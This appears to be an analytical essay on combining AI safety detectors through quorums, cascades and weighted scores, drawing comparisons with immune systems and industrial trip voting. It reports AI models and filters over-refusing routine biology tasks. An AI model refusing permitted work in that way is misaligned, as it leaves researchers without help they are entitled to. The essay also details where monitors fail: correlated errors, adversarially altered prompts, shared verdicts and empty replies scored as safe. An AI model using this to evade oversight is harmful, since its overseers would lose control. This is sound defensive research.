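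This suggests that developers of AI triggers could deal directly with a known common cause of false alarms. If one kind of harmless document sets off every detector, they could retrain the detectors on such documents or recognise them beforehand.

### Tens of thousands of cells and a handful of detectors

The immune system can use very insensitive T cells because it has so many of them. *Modes of Communication between T Cells and Relevance for Immune Responses* (Uhl and Gérard, 2020) puts the share that recognises any given antigen at one in 100,000 to one in a million. Yin and colleagues estimate that a foreign peptide activates five out of 40,000 cells, a true positive rate of about 0.01% per cell. Five AI detectors with that rate would be useless under any quorum.

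The two systems also differ in how much a missing signal tells us. Nearly all T cells are unresponsive to nearly every peptide, so one T cell's lack of response gives almost no information, and the immune system has little reason to count it. When a good AI detector does not fire, that is evidence of safety, so the weighted rule counts it.

T cells also start out more varied than AI detectors, because their receptors are largely random, while AI developers tend to reuse models, training data and methods. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* found that the average correlation between detectors of hidden tampering was above 0.6, and that some pairs were almost identical. Good detectors also agree when they are right, so this figure doesn't measure only shared errors. But combinations of these detectors gave mixed results on new data, and some did worse than the individual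 detectors.

Adding a member to a small group can make it less accurate. When Kohli removed Gemini 2.5 Pro from the panel of nine language models, the majority's accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points. Six of the nine possible removals improved accuracy, though most of the changes were small.

These differences weaken the case for an AI quorum. The success of a huge pool of unreliable T cells gives no reason to expect the same from five unreliable detectors. The quorum is also only the body's second line of defence, and according to Bretscher it fails if the thymus lets too many self-reactive cells through. An AI developer should likewise improve or remove poor detectors before combining them.

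### T cells influence one another's votes

A vote is most informative when the voters decide independently, but active T cells help to activate others. *Competition for IL-2 between Regulatory and Effector T Cells* (Höfer, Krichevsky and Altan-Bonnet, 2012) estimates this effect in a lymph node. An active T cell releases about ten molecules of IL-2 a second and can take up at most about one. Without regulatory T cells, 200 active cells would raise the IL-2 concentration to about 600 picomolar in two days, enough to affect even weakly activated T cells throughout the node.

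The lymph node's roughly 250,000 regulatory T cells keep the IL-2 concentration below 0.15 picomolar, which is too low for the active cells to affect one another much. Once there are about 2,000 active cells, the concentration reaches about 1 picomolar. Strongly activated cells can respond to that level by producing more IL-2 receptors, which makes them still more sensitive, and they can then outcompete the regulatory cells.

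The number of active T cells is not a count of independent detections. Some cells are active partly because their neighbours are. Others are copies, since an activated T cell divides into cells with the same receptor. If one self-reactive cell divided three times, its one detection would be counted eight times.

This helps the body turn a few rare cells into an effective response, but AI detectors that shared their verdicts would lose much of the benefit of voting. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) tested groups of three AI agents. In some groups the agents debated questions, and in others they only reconsidered their own answers. After twelve rounds, the debating groups were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, and the others to 1.70 to 2.10. By the formula for the effective number, this corresponds to a correlation of 0.90 to 0.97 among the debaters and 0.21 to 0.38 among the others.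 Debate was only slightly more accurate than a vote on the agents' first answers.

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that a single round of debate can remove the disagreement that would have shown which answers needed checking. *POIROT* (2026) cites classic research on a similar effect in people, called information cascades, in which people who see others' judgements before making their own may settle on the most visible option instead of the most accurate one.

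These experiments tested agents answering questions, not safety detectors, but the same thing could happen whenever one detector sees another's verdict. A quorum is still worth using, but each detector should report before it learns what the others found, and the trigger should count those first reports. One detector could still cause others to run, as long as they examine the case without seeing its verdict.

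### A quorum that depends on the surroundings

The immune system's quorum varies because regulatory T cells adjust it. *Regulatory T Cell (Treg)* compares these cells to a rheostat, which adjusts a current instead of just switching it on or off. An AI trigger usually has the same quorum everywhere, although the cases it handles vary at least as much as the immune system's.

In the earlier example with five independent detectors, exactly three signals mean a 1.8% chance of danger if 1 case in 10,000 is dangerous, but a 79% chance if 1 in 50 is. Danger becomes more likely than not at four signals in the first setting and at three in the second. The quorum could also be higher for a type of harmless work that often sets off several detectors. This would correspond to the extra regulatory T cells for a sticky self peptide.

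An adjustable quorum gives attackers something else to manipulate. If requests from security teams had a higher quorum, an attacker could claim to work for one. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), which proposes AI safeguards based on biological mechanisms, describes a partial defense. The software labels each piece of text with its origin before the model reads it, so a user's message can't pass as a system instruction however it is worded. A trigger could set its quorum using similar labels or verified account information instead of the user's claims. The paper also compares regulatory T cells to a rule that lowers confidence in retrieved text when it conflicts with a tool's results. That rule changes how much one source counts but leaves the number of detectors that must agree unchanged.

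Yin and colleagues' simulation illustrates the risk of adjusting in the other direction. In it, T cells that have responded to a real infection become easier to activate, which is how the infection leads to autoimmunity. A developer might similarly make all the detectors more sensitive after a confirmed attack. If that raised each detector's false positive rate from 5% to 10%, the false positive rate for a trigger that needs three of five detectors to agree would rise from 0.12% to 0.86%, about seven times as high, even if the detectors' errors were independent. A temporary change limited to the account or task under attack would do less harm than one applied to every user.

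This difference is another reason to change the design. A fixed quorum is easier to test and explain, but the same quorum can't be right for settings with very different base rates.

### Gradual immune responses and sudden shutdowns

Uhl and Gérard describe how T cells match the size of their response to the amount and strength of the antigen. This graded response is compatible with a threshold in each cell. According to Höfer and colleagues, feedback from IL-2 can turn a gradual increase in antigen into an all-or-nothing decision by each cell about whether to multiply. Because the cells differ in sensitivity, more of them multiply as the antigen increases, and the overall response grows smoothly.

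A trigger with five detectors can receive anywhere from zero to five signals, but a simple quorum of three treats three signals the same as five and two the same as none. A developer could use the intermediate counts to choose a milder response, such as a closer check or a pause.

Immune responses also take time. Höfer and colleagues estimate that, after the first two days, the active cells may need another day or two to become numerous enough to overcome the regulatory cells' defences. Many mistaken responses can therefore die out while they are still small. The IL-2 from a strong response also prepares nearby regulatory T cells to release IL-10, a signalling protein that suppresses the response later. A shutdown, by contrast, takes full effect immediately, so a false alarm interrupts every task at once. This weakens the case for using an immune-style quorum to trigger a shutdown directly,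 and favours starting with a step that is easy to reverse.

Milder first steps help less when all the detectors make the same mistake, because the number raising an alarm can jump straight from zero to five. Similarly, superantigens activate so many T cells at once that the body goes into shock before the usual restraints can take effect.

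## How are safety detectors combined in practice, and does a biological quorum do better?

Developers usually combine safety detectors in one of three ways. The trigger can fire when any detector does, it can add up the detectors' scores, or it can use a cascade, in which a detector that needs little compute runs first, and one that needs more runs when a case needs a closer look.

A system that triggers when any detector fires has a quorum of one. Anthropic's older system worked this way, since either its prompt classifier or its answer classifier could block an exchange. A cascade that runs a more compute-intensive detector only after the first one fires, and triggers only if both fire, has a quorum of two out of two. It uses less compute than an ordinary vote because the second detector rarely runs. The table compares these rules with one that sums the detectors' scores, using two of the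 independent detectors from earlier, each with a true positive rate of 80%, a false positive rate of 5% and scores that follow a bell curve.

| Trigger | True positive rate | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either detector fires | 96% | 9.75% |
| Sum of scores, same false positive rate | 98.7% | 9.75% |
| Both detectors fire | 64% | 0.25% |
| Sum of scores, same false positive rate | 76.1% | 0.25% |

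The sum does better at both false positive rates, but it requires running both detectors on every case. If the cheap detector costs c₁ per case, the expensive one costs c₂, and the cheap one passes on a share e of cases, then a cascade costs:

average cost per case = c₁ + e × c₂

### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two text classifiers. The first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade averages 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first classifier accounts for 77% of that. Any large further saving therefore had to come from a first classifier that used less compute.

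The team replaced it with a linear probe, which takes almost no compute. The probe passed on about 5.5% of real traffic, so the same formula gives 0.055 units of compute, an eighth of 0.43. The team also found a reduction of about eightfold. Compared with running one large classifier on every exchange, compute fell about 40-fold, though newer models and more efficient software contributed to that.

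The first stage of a cascade can have a low threshold because a false alarm there leads only to a second check. But an attack it misses never reaches the second stage, so the cascade can't catch more attacks than its first detector.

In the final system, the second stage adds the two scores instead of giving the text classifier the last word:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

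Each score is a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the detector's estimated probability of harm. Suppose the probe's estimate is 95% and the classifier's is 12%. Their logits are 2.94 and −1.99, and the final score is 0.72. If the system refused whenever the score was above 0 (an illustrative threshold), it would refuse this exchange. A vote that required both estimates to be above 50% would let it through.

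The team compared these combinations on about 7,000 exchanges from people it had recruited to attack the model. It set every combination to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chats. The probe and a small text classifier together let through the fewest harmful answers. Two text classifiers together did only modestly better than the better one alone, although they cost more to run.

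The likely reason is that the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested this with a rank correlation, which measures how similarly two detectors rank the same exchanges from least to most suspicious. The correlation was lower between the probe and the small text classifier than between the two text classifiers. Gorbett and colleagues' less encouraging results came from pairing probes with other probes.

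The rank correlation covers only attempted attacks, so it gives some evidence about shared misses but none about shared false alarms. It also isn't a correlation between the detectors' errors, since two good detectors should agree that some attacks are worse than others. The team chose the weights for each pair on the same exchanges it used for testing, which makes every combination look slightly better than it is. This probably matters little for the probe and the small classifier, because equal weights did nearly as well.

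| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in reduced compute. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two before it, but the figures come from different periods and the difference may mean little. On its own, the probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the text classifiers did. The improvement in security over the two intermediate systems is uncertain because testers found very few serious vulnerabilities: one in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, five in 569,000 on the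 cascade of text classifiers and two in 226,000 on the single classifier.

### Google's cascade for uncertain cases

Anthropic's probe can clear an exchange by itself but can't refuse one. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a cascade whose probe can do both. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, and as an attack if the score is above an upper one. A Gemini model, which takes more compute than the probe, classifies only the prompts that score in between.

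When the cascade sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could also outperform Flash alone with roughly a fiftieth of the compute. Sending more than the optimal share of cases to Flash raised the error rate, so the probe was more accurate than Flash on the cases it classified with high confidence.

The two detectors have different strengths. Flash missed 21% of the attacks rewritten as stories, about half the share that the probe missed. The probe did better on attacks that used published tricks, missing 2.4% compared with 8.7% for Flash. It also raised false alarms on fewer harmless questions about security, 6.7% compared with 14.1%.

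Cascades that used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage, which is more powerful and more expensive than Flash, had higher error rates at every level of cost. These comparisons are uncertain because the error bars for most versions overlap and the team compared thresholds on its test data. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the detectors.

### Alarms from any of several classifiers

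In a cascade, a mistake by the first detector can hide a case from the others. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested the opposite arrangement, in which extra classifiers check what the main one has passed. An automated attack altered 100 harmful prompts to fool the main classifier, which then scored 49 of them as safe. Leong gave these 49 to up to three other classifiers and raised an alarm if any of them disagreed with the main classifier by more than that classifier did on 95% of ordinary prompts.

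The best single extra classifier caught 46 of the 49 prompts, and the best pair caught 48, as did all three together. On their own, the two classifiers in that pair missed 3 and 12. If their misses were independent, about 0.7 prompts would get past both on average, and one did. That fits independence, but 49 prompts are too few to rule out a fair amount of correlation.

The third classifier caught nothing extra and could only add false alarms. Each classifier disagrees with the main one on about 5% of ordinary prompts by design. The combined false positive rate is between 5% and 10% with two classifiers and between 5% and 15% with three, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. Leong did not raise the thresholds to keep the combined rate constant, so the comparison favours larger groups.

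Classifiers with a different architecture had no clear advantage. The extra classifier that disagreed most with the main one on attacked prompts had the same architecture but a different training history. But four classifiers are too few to show that architecture doesn't matter.

The attack in this test also targeted only the main classifier. In a separate test, Leong attacked two versions of one classifier at once. Of 13 prompts that both versions had originally scored as unsafe, six got past both.

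Most of Leong's study concerns drift, meaning changes in a classifier's inputs after deployment. Drift matters for any combination of detectors because weights and quorums depend on error rates measured earlier. Leong's drift alarm compares a classifier's latest scores with a reference set and goes off when their distributions differ too much. In 694 of 800 simulated runs, it went off after the change and stayed silent on a matching run with no change. Using the latest 100 scores, it took about 40 inputs on average to detect the change. Most of the simulated changes replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, so the test shows that the alarm detects a change in scores, which is easier than detecting a loss of accuracy.

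The drift alarm also needs to be calibrated on realistic data. When Leong calibrated it on one kind of harmless text and ran it on a mixture that included code and fiction, its false positive rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating it on the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

Leong found a simpler fault that could completely defeat a quorum. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, used up their allowed output before giving a score. With a limit of 16 tokens, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave no valid scores in 100 attempts, and the software recorded a default score for each empty reply. If that default meant "safe", five such detectors with the same limit would all fail to flag an attack, a common-cause failure unrelated to what they can recognise. Leong recommends treating an empty reply as a detector failure.

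### An artificial immune system from the 1990s

Computer scientists copied immune mechanisms long before today's AI models existed. Hofmeyr and Forrest's *Immunity by Design* describes a system that detects intrusions into a local computer network. It treats the network's normal connections as self and unfamiliar ones as foreign. The system represents each connection as a 49-bit string that encodes the two computers' addresses and the service they are using.

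Each computer creates its own detectors, which are random strings of the same length. A detector matches a connection if the two have the same bits in at least 12 consecutive positions. The system deletes any new detector that matches a connection during a trial period, much as the thymus removes self-reactive T cells.

This leaves the same gap as in the thymus, because a detector can match a legitimate connection that didn't occur during its trial. Hofmeyr and Forrest recorded 50 days of traffic on a network of 50 machines and used the first 43 days for training and the last seven for testing. In those seven days, 137 legitimate connections that hadn't occurred in training appeared about four times each. If every appearance had set off an alarm, there would have been 78 false alarms a day.

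An activation threshold reduces this number by letting a detector raise an alarm only after it has matched several times. Its count of matches gradually falls back to zero. Hofmeyr and Forrest's longer account, *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System* (1999), explains the biological model. A T cell becomes active only when several hundred of its receptors bind within a short time, since each bond soon breaks. The threshold is therefore modelled on a process inside one cell, and a single detector can reach it alone.

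A second mechanism is closer to a quorum. When a detector records its first match, the activation threshold falls by one for every detector on that computer, and it later drifts back up. If the threshold starts at ten matches and four different detectors each match something once, any detector then needs only six matches to activate. The system can therefore detect an attack that comes from many places and matches each detector only a few times. Hofmeyr and Forrest compare this to the signalling proteins that make nearby immune cells more sensitive during inflammation.

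The system also needs a person to provide a second signal. After an alarm, it waits for a set time, such as 24 hours, for an e-mail confirming that the threat is real. If none arrives, it treats the alarm as false and deletes the detector that raised it. People confirm real alarms instead of reporting false ones because an attacker could send false-alarm reports to train the system to ignore an attack. Confirming real alarms is also less work, because false ones are much more common. But if nobody confirms a real alarm, the system deletes the detector that correctly raised it. A day's wait would also be far too long for an AI agent that can run a damaging command in seconds.

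The 1999 account reports that the system detected intrusions effectively with a low false positive rate. Later researchers criticised the field for its shallow use of biology. Greensmith, Whitbrook and Aickelin, in *Artificial Immune Systems*, distinguish a first generation of methods based on simplified immune models from a second that drew on closer collaboration with immunologists. *Self Tolerance by Tuning T-Cell Activation* repeats the criticism and proposes a detector based on the theory that immune cells adjust their own activation thresholds.

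Some recent security designs do use a vote. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Swarms for Autonomous Grid Security in Industrial IoT* (2026), a software agent that detects something suspicious on an industrial network sends its neighbours a request to check the same data with their own models. Votes from agents closer to the threat count more, and the agents quarantine a device only if the weighted votes pass a threshold and enough agents support the decision. But the request reveals that another agent has found something suspicious, which could influence the neighbours' votes if they were language models.

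### A bacterial quorum among simulated agents

*Do Biological Structural Guarantees Earn Their Complexity?* (Banu, 2026) directly compared a quorum modelled on bacteria with simpler rules. The test simulated groups of 5, 10 or 20 agents, some of which an attacker had compromised, and used no language models. At each time step, every agent produced a suspicion score between 0 and 1, drawn from a bell curve with an average of 0.15 for normal agents and 0.80 for compromised ones, and a standard deviation of 0.15 for both.

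In the bacterial version, all the agents add their scores to a shared pool, like bacteria releasing a signalling molecule. The pool loses half its contents every five steps, and an alarm goes off when the total rises above a threshold. Banu compared this with an alarm that goes off when any agent scores above 0.5 and with one that goes off when at least half the agents do. The table shows the share of time steps in which each rule detected the compromise.

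| Compromised agents | Bacterial quorum | Any agent | Majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 of 10 | 71.1% | 100% | 5.2% |
| 8 of 20 | 86.6% | 100% | 0.5% |
| 4 of 20 | 74.8% | 100% | 0.0% |

When no agent was compromised, the bacterial quorum and the majority rule gave essentially no false alarms, while the any-agent rule gave them in 5% to 18% of time steps. Banu concludes that the bacterial quorum strikes a balance that neither alternative does, and repeats this in a later paper, *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*.

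The claim is true of those two alternatives, but the majority vote had almost no chance. When four of ten agents are compromised, only those four should give a high score, and the vote needs five, so it can succeed only if a normal agent makes a mistake at the same moment. Under Marshall and colleagues' condition, the required share of votes should have been below the roughly 40% of agents that fire during an attack.

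Banu's bell curves can be used to calculate how a better voting rule would perform. A normal agent scores above 0.5 only when it is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its average, which happens 0.98% of the time. A compromised agent does so 97.7% of the time. If the agents are independent, at least five of the ten score above 0.5 in 5.3% of time steps. This is very close to the 5.2% in Banu's results, so the same method can be trusted for other quorums.

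With a quorum of three, the vote succeeds whenever at least three of the four compromised agents fire:

0.977^4 + 4 × 0.977^3 × 0.023 ≈ 99.7%

With no compromised agents, a false alarm needs at least three of ten normal agents to fire together:

Σ C(10, i) × 0.0098^i × 0.9902^(10 − i), summed over i from 3 to 10 ≈ 0.011%

| Rule for ten agents | Detection with four compromised | False alarms with none compromised |
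| --- | --- | --- |
| Two votes | more than 99.9% | 0.41% |
| Three votes | 99.7% | 0.011% |
| Four votes | 91.7% | 0.0002% |
| Five votes (Banu's majority) | 5.3% | practically zero |
| Bacterial quorum (Banu's result) | 71.1% | 0.0% |

A plain vote of three out of ten detects far more than the bacterial quorum and gives about one false alarm in 9,000 time steps. A developer who wants practically no false alarms could require four votes, which still detects 91.7%. In the 300,000 harmless time steps that Banu simulated, a vote of four would give about half a false alarm on average, which is indistinguishable from the bacterial quorum's result. For 20 agents, a quorum of four would detect about 92% of time steps with four compromised agents and nearly all time steps with eight. Its false positive rate would be 0.004%.

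The bacterial quorum's misses seem to come mostly from a slow start. Four compromised and six normal agents add about 4.15 to the pool per step, and the pool keeps 87% of its contents each step, so it would level off at about 32. The threshold is 10 times the natural logarithm of the number of agents, or about 23 for ten agents. Starting from empty, the pool needs nine or ten steps to reach it. Each run lasted 30 steps, so the alarm should be on about 70% of the time, and Banu found 71.1%. The bacterial quorum therefore probably found the compromise in almost every run, but roughly ten steps late. That delay could be acceptable for a slow attack, but not for an agent that can delete a database in one step.

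The threshold also has a problem with larger groups, because normal agents add a little to the pool too. Their total contribution grows in proportion to their number, while the threshold grows only with the logarithm of that number. With 20 normal agents, the pool settles at about 25, below the threshold of 30. With 30, it would settle at about 38, above the threshold of 34, and the alarm would stay on permanently. Banu also derives a threshold that grows in proportion to the number of agents, which would prevent this.

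Banu tried a different immune-style detector on a real language model, Gemma 4 27B. To raise an alarm, it needed output that differed from the model's normal output and a second signal, either a failed built-in check or a repeat of the anomaly. It caught one in five manipulative prompts and gave no false alarms on five clean ones. With so few clean prompts, even a detector with a 20% false positive rate would have had about a one-in-three chance of giving none. The detector also judged each prompt alone, so an anomaly could not repeat.

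The attackers were easy to find in the simulation because the compromised agents reported their own high suspicion. Banu acknowledges that real compromised agents may change their behaviour to avoid detection. The simulation also drew each agent's random variation independently, so several normal agents almost never gave a false alarm together. The three-out-of-ten vote depends on this independence just as much as the bacterial quorum does. If all ten agents copied one verdict in 1% of harmless time steps, the vote's false positive rate would roughly double, from 0.011% to 0.021%.

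A decaying pool could have an advantage over a vote when shared errors are brief. Suppose something harmless raises the scores of all ten normal agents to 0.8 for one step. Any vote would fire, but the pool would rise only from about 12.5 to 19, still below its threshold of 23. If the scores stayed high for a second step, the pool would reach about 24 and trigger the alarm. The pool would therefore not help with an authorised security test that looks like an attack throughout.

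Developers can get this protection without a bacterial quorum. Anthropic's probe uses a running average of its scores, in which older tokens count for less, so one misleading token is unlikely to cause a refusal. Hofmeyr and Forrest's decaying count of matches works similarly. Both methods accumulate evidence over time from one detector, and a developer could do the same for each detector before counting votes.

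Banu's later paper considers shared errors, but only between an AI agent and a second agent that checks its work. Neither of Banu's papers tests the bacterial quorum on agents that make the same mistakes.

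## Should a refusal and a shutdown need the same quorum?

A mistaken refusal usually leaves one user without an answer, while a mistaken shutdown can interrupt everyone who uses a system. The best quorum therefore depends on what the trigger does as well as on how good the detectors are.

### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Let P be the probability that a case is dangerous, given the detectors' reports. Let F be the cost of responding to a harmless case, and M the harm that responding to a dangerous case would prevent. For cases with the same reports, responding costs (1 − P)F on average in false alarms, and not responding costs PM on average in misses. A response is worthwhile when PM is larger than (1 − P)F, or:

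P / (1 − P) > F / M

The trigger should respond when the odds of danger exceed the harm from a false alarm divided by the harm from a miss.

Take the five independent detectors from earlier, each with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the odds start at 1 to 9,999. Each alarm multiplies them by 0.80/0.05, or 16, and each silent detector multiplies them by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. After three alarms and two silences, the odds are:

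(1 / 9,999) × 16³ × 0.2105² ≈ 0.018

That is a 1.8% chance of danger. Since 1/0.018 is about 55, a response is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 55 times as harmful as a false alarm. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of alarms. Its last two columns assume the detectors share some of their errors.

| Alarms out of five | Chance of danger, independent errors | Lowest M/F that justifies a response | Chance of danger, shared errors | Lowest M/F that justifies a response |
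| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 0.0003% | 318,000 | 0.003% | 29,300 |
| Two | 0.02% | 4,200 | 0.02% | 4,700 |
| Three | 1.8% | 55 | 0.10% | 960 |
| Four | 58% | 0.72 | 0.54% | 185 |
| Five | 99% | 0.01 | 4.2% | 23 |

If the detectors' errors are independent, the thresholds are so far apart that a developer needs only a rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. For example, the developer should require three alarms whether a miss is 100 or 1,000 times as bad.

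Shared errors matter much more, because a harmless case that has set off four detectors is quite likely to set off the fifth. Multiplying the odds by 16 for every alarm is correct only if the detectors' errors are independent. The last two columns use the earlier model in which some cases are harder than others, with an error correlation of 0.2 among both harmless and dangerous cases. In that model, five alarms mean a 4.2% chance of danger, compared with 99% if errors are independent.

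The result depends on how the detectors come to share errors. In the earlier beta-factor example, the chance of danger was only 0.42% after five alarms, but it is still 58% after exactly four, because copying produces either no alarms or five. Four alarms would then be far stronger evidence of danger than five, and a simple quorum can't take that into account.

### Refusing, pausing and shutting down

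Suppose wrongly refusing one request does 1 unit of harm, wrongly pausing one task does 0.2, and wrongly shutting down a service does 10,000. Suppose also that each response would prevent 2,000 units of harm if the danger were real. These numbers are invented, but they show how far apart the quorums can be.

| Response | M/F | Alarms needed, independent errors | Alarms needed, shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
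| Pause one task | 10,000 | Two | Two |
| Refuse one request | 2,000 | Three | Three |
| Shut down the service | 0.2 | Five | Five are not enough |

The comparison still overstates the case for a shutdown. If refusing a request already prevents the harm, shutting down the service prevents no further harm, so M for the shutdown is zero. A shutdown makes sense only when the danger goes beyond one request, for example when an agent has stolen access keys and can keep using them.

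A service also handles so many requests that even a strict quorum will sometimes produce a false alarm. Suppose it receives ten million harmless requests a day and shuts down whenever any one of them reaches the quorum. With independent detectors, a quorum of four out of five would cause about 300 false shutdowns a day, and a unanimous vote would still cause about three. Shutting down a large service should therefore require evidence from many requests, or direct evidence that the system itself has malfunctioned, rather than the votes on a single request.

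A pause can need much less evidence, and one detector may be enough. In the first table, one alarm is very weak evidence because the other four detectors have also run without raising an alarm. If only one detector has run, its alarm means a 0.16% chance of danger, and a response is worthwhile if a miss is at least 625 times as bad as a false alarm. The system could pause the task, run the other four detectors and continue if too few of them agree. This resembles the cascades described earlier, except that the task has to wait for the result.

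The burden of such a pause depends on whether software or a person does the checking. A detector with a false positive rate of 5% would pause one harmless task in twenty. If an automatic check takes ten seconds, the average delay is half a second per harmless task. If a person needs half an hour for each check, a million harmless tasks would require about 25,000 hours of work. Sending people only the cases with three or more alarms would cut that to about 630 hours.

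### False refusals in biology

Biologists who use AI models already face many false refusals. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Each received 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. The combinations refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones, and nearly all refused a larger share of the routine tasks.

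One routine task is a request for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles antivenom work. One hazardous task is a request for a way to produce an unnamed protein, which only the attached sequence reveals to be a toxin. Most refusals came from filters that the AI companies run separately from the model. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, and the model itself refused another 4%. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (correlation 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the wording of the request triggers both kinds of refusal.

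If a filter fires more often on harmless tasks than on dangerous ones, its alarm is evidence against danger, and a quorum of such filters would make things worse. This conclusion applies to hazards that the researchers deliberately hid in data. The same filters may do much better against people who openly ask for something dangerous. Wintermute and colleagues also say that the routine tasks are not completely safe, so a cautious developer might refuse some of them.

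In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) asked three Claude models to screen 844 protein sequences, of which 482 were safe stand-ins for dangerous toxins and 362 were harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 136 of the harmless sequences (38%), and Claude Opus 4.8 declined 24 (7%). Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected only one harmless sequence, for supposedly containing invalid letters, but it also cleared all 482 toxin stand-ins.

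A developer could treat a model's refusal to assess a sequence as an alarm. Sonnet declined 83% of the toxin stand-ins, 2.2 times its rate for harmless sequences, and Opus declined 76%, 11.5 times its rate. If 1 sequence in 10,000 were dangerous, acting on Sonnet's refusals would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least 4,500 times as bad as a false alarm. For Opus, the threshold is about 870 times. A specialised classifier did better than either model, catching 98.8% of the toxin stand-ins with a false positive rate of 8%. Opus caught 83% at the same false positive rate when both its refusals and its warnings counted as alarms.

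These models refused to judge a sequence, which is different from refusing to help someone work with it. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to requests for help with protein design. Its prompts came in sets of three that described the same task but named a harmless, borderline or potentially dangerous protein. Refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models. Grok 4.20 was best at telling the risk levels apart, although it ranked only seventh for how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse than earlier versions at telling the levels apart, and it didn't refuse more of the dangerous requests.

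A model that refuses more isn't necessarily safer. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models and found that most answered the large majority of harmless biology questions, and that a model can refuse more of the dangerous questions without refusing more of the harmless ones. Much of the problem is therefore poor detection, which a different quorum can't fix.

False refusals do more harm when an agent is working through a long task because, as Weidener and colleagues point out, a refusal at any step ends the whole process. If each of ten steps had an independent 5% chance of a false refusal, 40% of harmless projects would fail. A three-out-of-five quorum, with a false positive rate of 0.12% per step, would reduce that to about 1.2%. For an agent, a refusal can do nearly as much harm as shutting down the task, so a pause may be the better response.

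It is also easy to underestimate how often a system refuses harmless work. Ali and colleagues' own screening software refused none of 288 legitimate plans for editing genes. If the plans were independent tests, the highest false positive rate consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, would be:

1 − 0.05^(1/288) ≈ 1%

But 280 of the plans differ only in the name of the gene, and all 288 come from three templates. Treating the templates as independent tests gives 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. Ali and colleagues report both figures. A developer who tests a quorum on many versions of the same harmless request could mistakenly count each version as an independent test.

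### When stopping is dangerous

Suppose an AI system controls the cooling of a chemical plant. Switching it off could damage the plant whether or not the alarm was right. Let S be the harm from stopping and D the harm from letting a dangerous system continue. A false alarm then costs S, and a correct shutdown prevents only D − S, because stopping still does harm. Putting these into the cost rule gives:

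P > S / D

If stopping does a tenth as much harm as the danger would, stopping is justified only if the chance of danger is above 10%. It takes four alarms from independent detectors to pass that threshold. With the shared errors in the first table, even five alarms aren't enough. If stopping does as much harm as continuing, no quorum can justify it.

A better solution is to change the response, which could be to hand control to a simpler program or a trained operator and switch the AI off once the plant is stable. Nuclear reactors similarly need cooling after the chain reaction stops, because the fuel keeps producing heat. If a safe handover is available, S becomes small and the trigger can use a lower quorum.

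The harm from stopping can also grow after developers have set the quorum. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses giving an advanced AI the goal of being shut down, so that it would switch itself off if it became capable enough. One objection is that the AI might work well for years before managing this, and by then people might depend on it so heavily, perhaps even for their survival, that its shutdown could be a disaster. A false alarm could be just as harmful if nobody had reviewed the quorum since the system was new.

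Conitzer also asks what people would do after a shutdown. If they restarted the AI at once and made the next shutdown harder to set off, the first one would have achieved nothing. Restarting it after studying what happened might be reasonable.

### How industrial safety systems vote

Nuclear and chemical plants have dealt with both kinds of error for decades. Their safety systems often measure one quantity, such as pressure, with three or four channels, each with its own sensor and electronics. The system trips, meaning it shuts down the equipment, when any two channels report a dangerous value. Engineers call this two-out-of-three or two-out-of-four voting.

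Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of missing a real danger and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, and that the channels fail independently. Real channels can be much more reliable, but round numbers make the voting rules easier to compare.

| Voting rule | Missed trips | Spurious trips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| One out of two | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two out of two | 2% | 0.01% |
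| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Two out of four | 0.0004% | 0.06% |

Two channels can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. A third channel reduces both, because a single faulty channel can neither cause a trip nor prevent one. With four channels, three have to fail before the system misses a danger. But four channels form six pairs that could cause a spurious trip, compared with three pairs among three channels, so spurious trips happen twice as often.

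The fourth channel is most useful when another one fails or needs repair. Operators can count the missing channel as a vote to trip or leave it out. Counting it as a vote turns a two-out-of-three system into one-out-of-two, so the plant trips by mistake far more often. Leaving it out gives two-out-of-two, which misses more dangers. But a two-out-of-four system that leaves out one channel becomes two-out-of-three, which still keeps both mistaken trips and missed dangers low.

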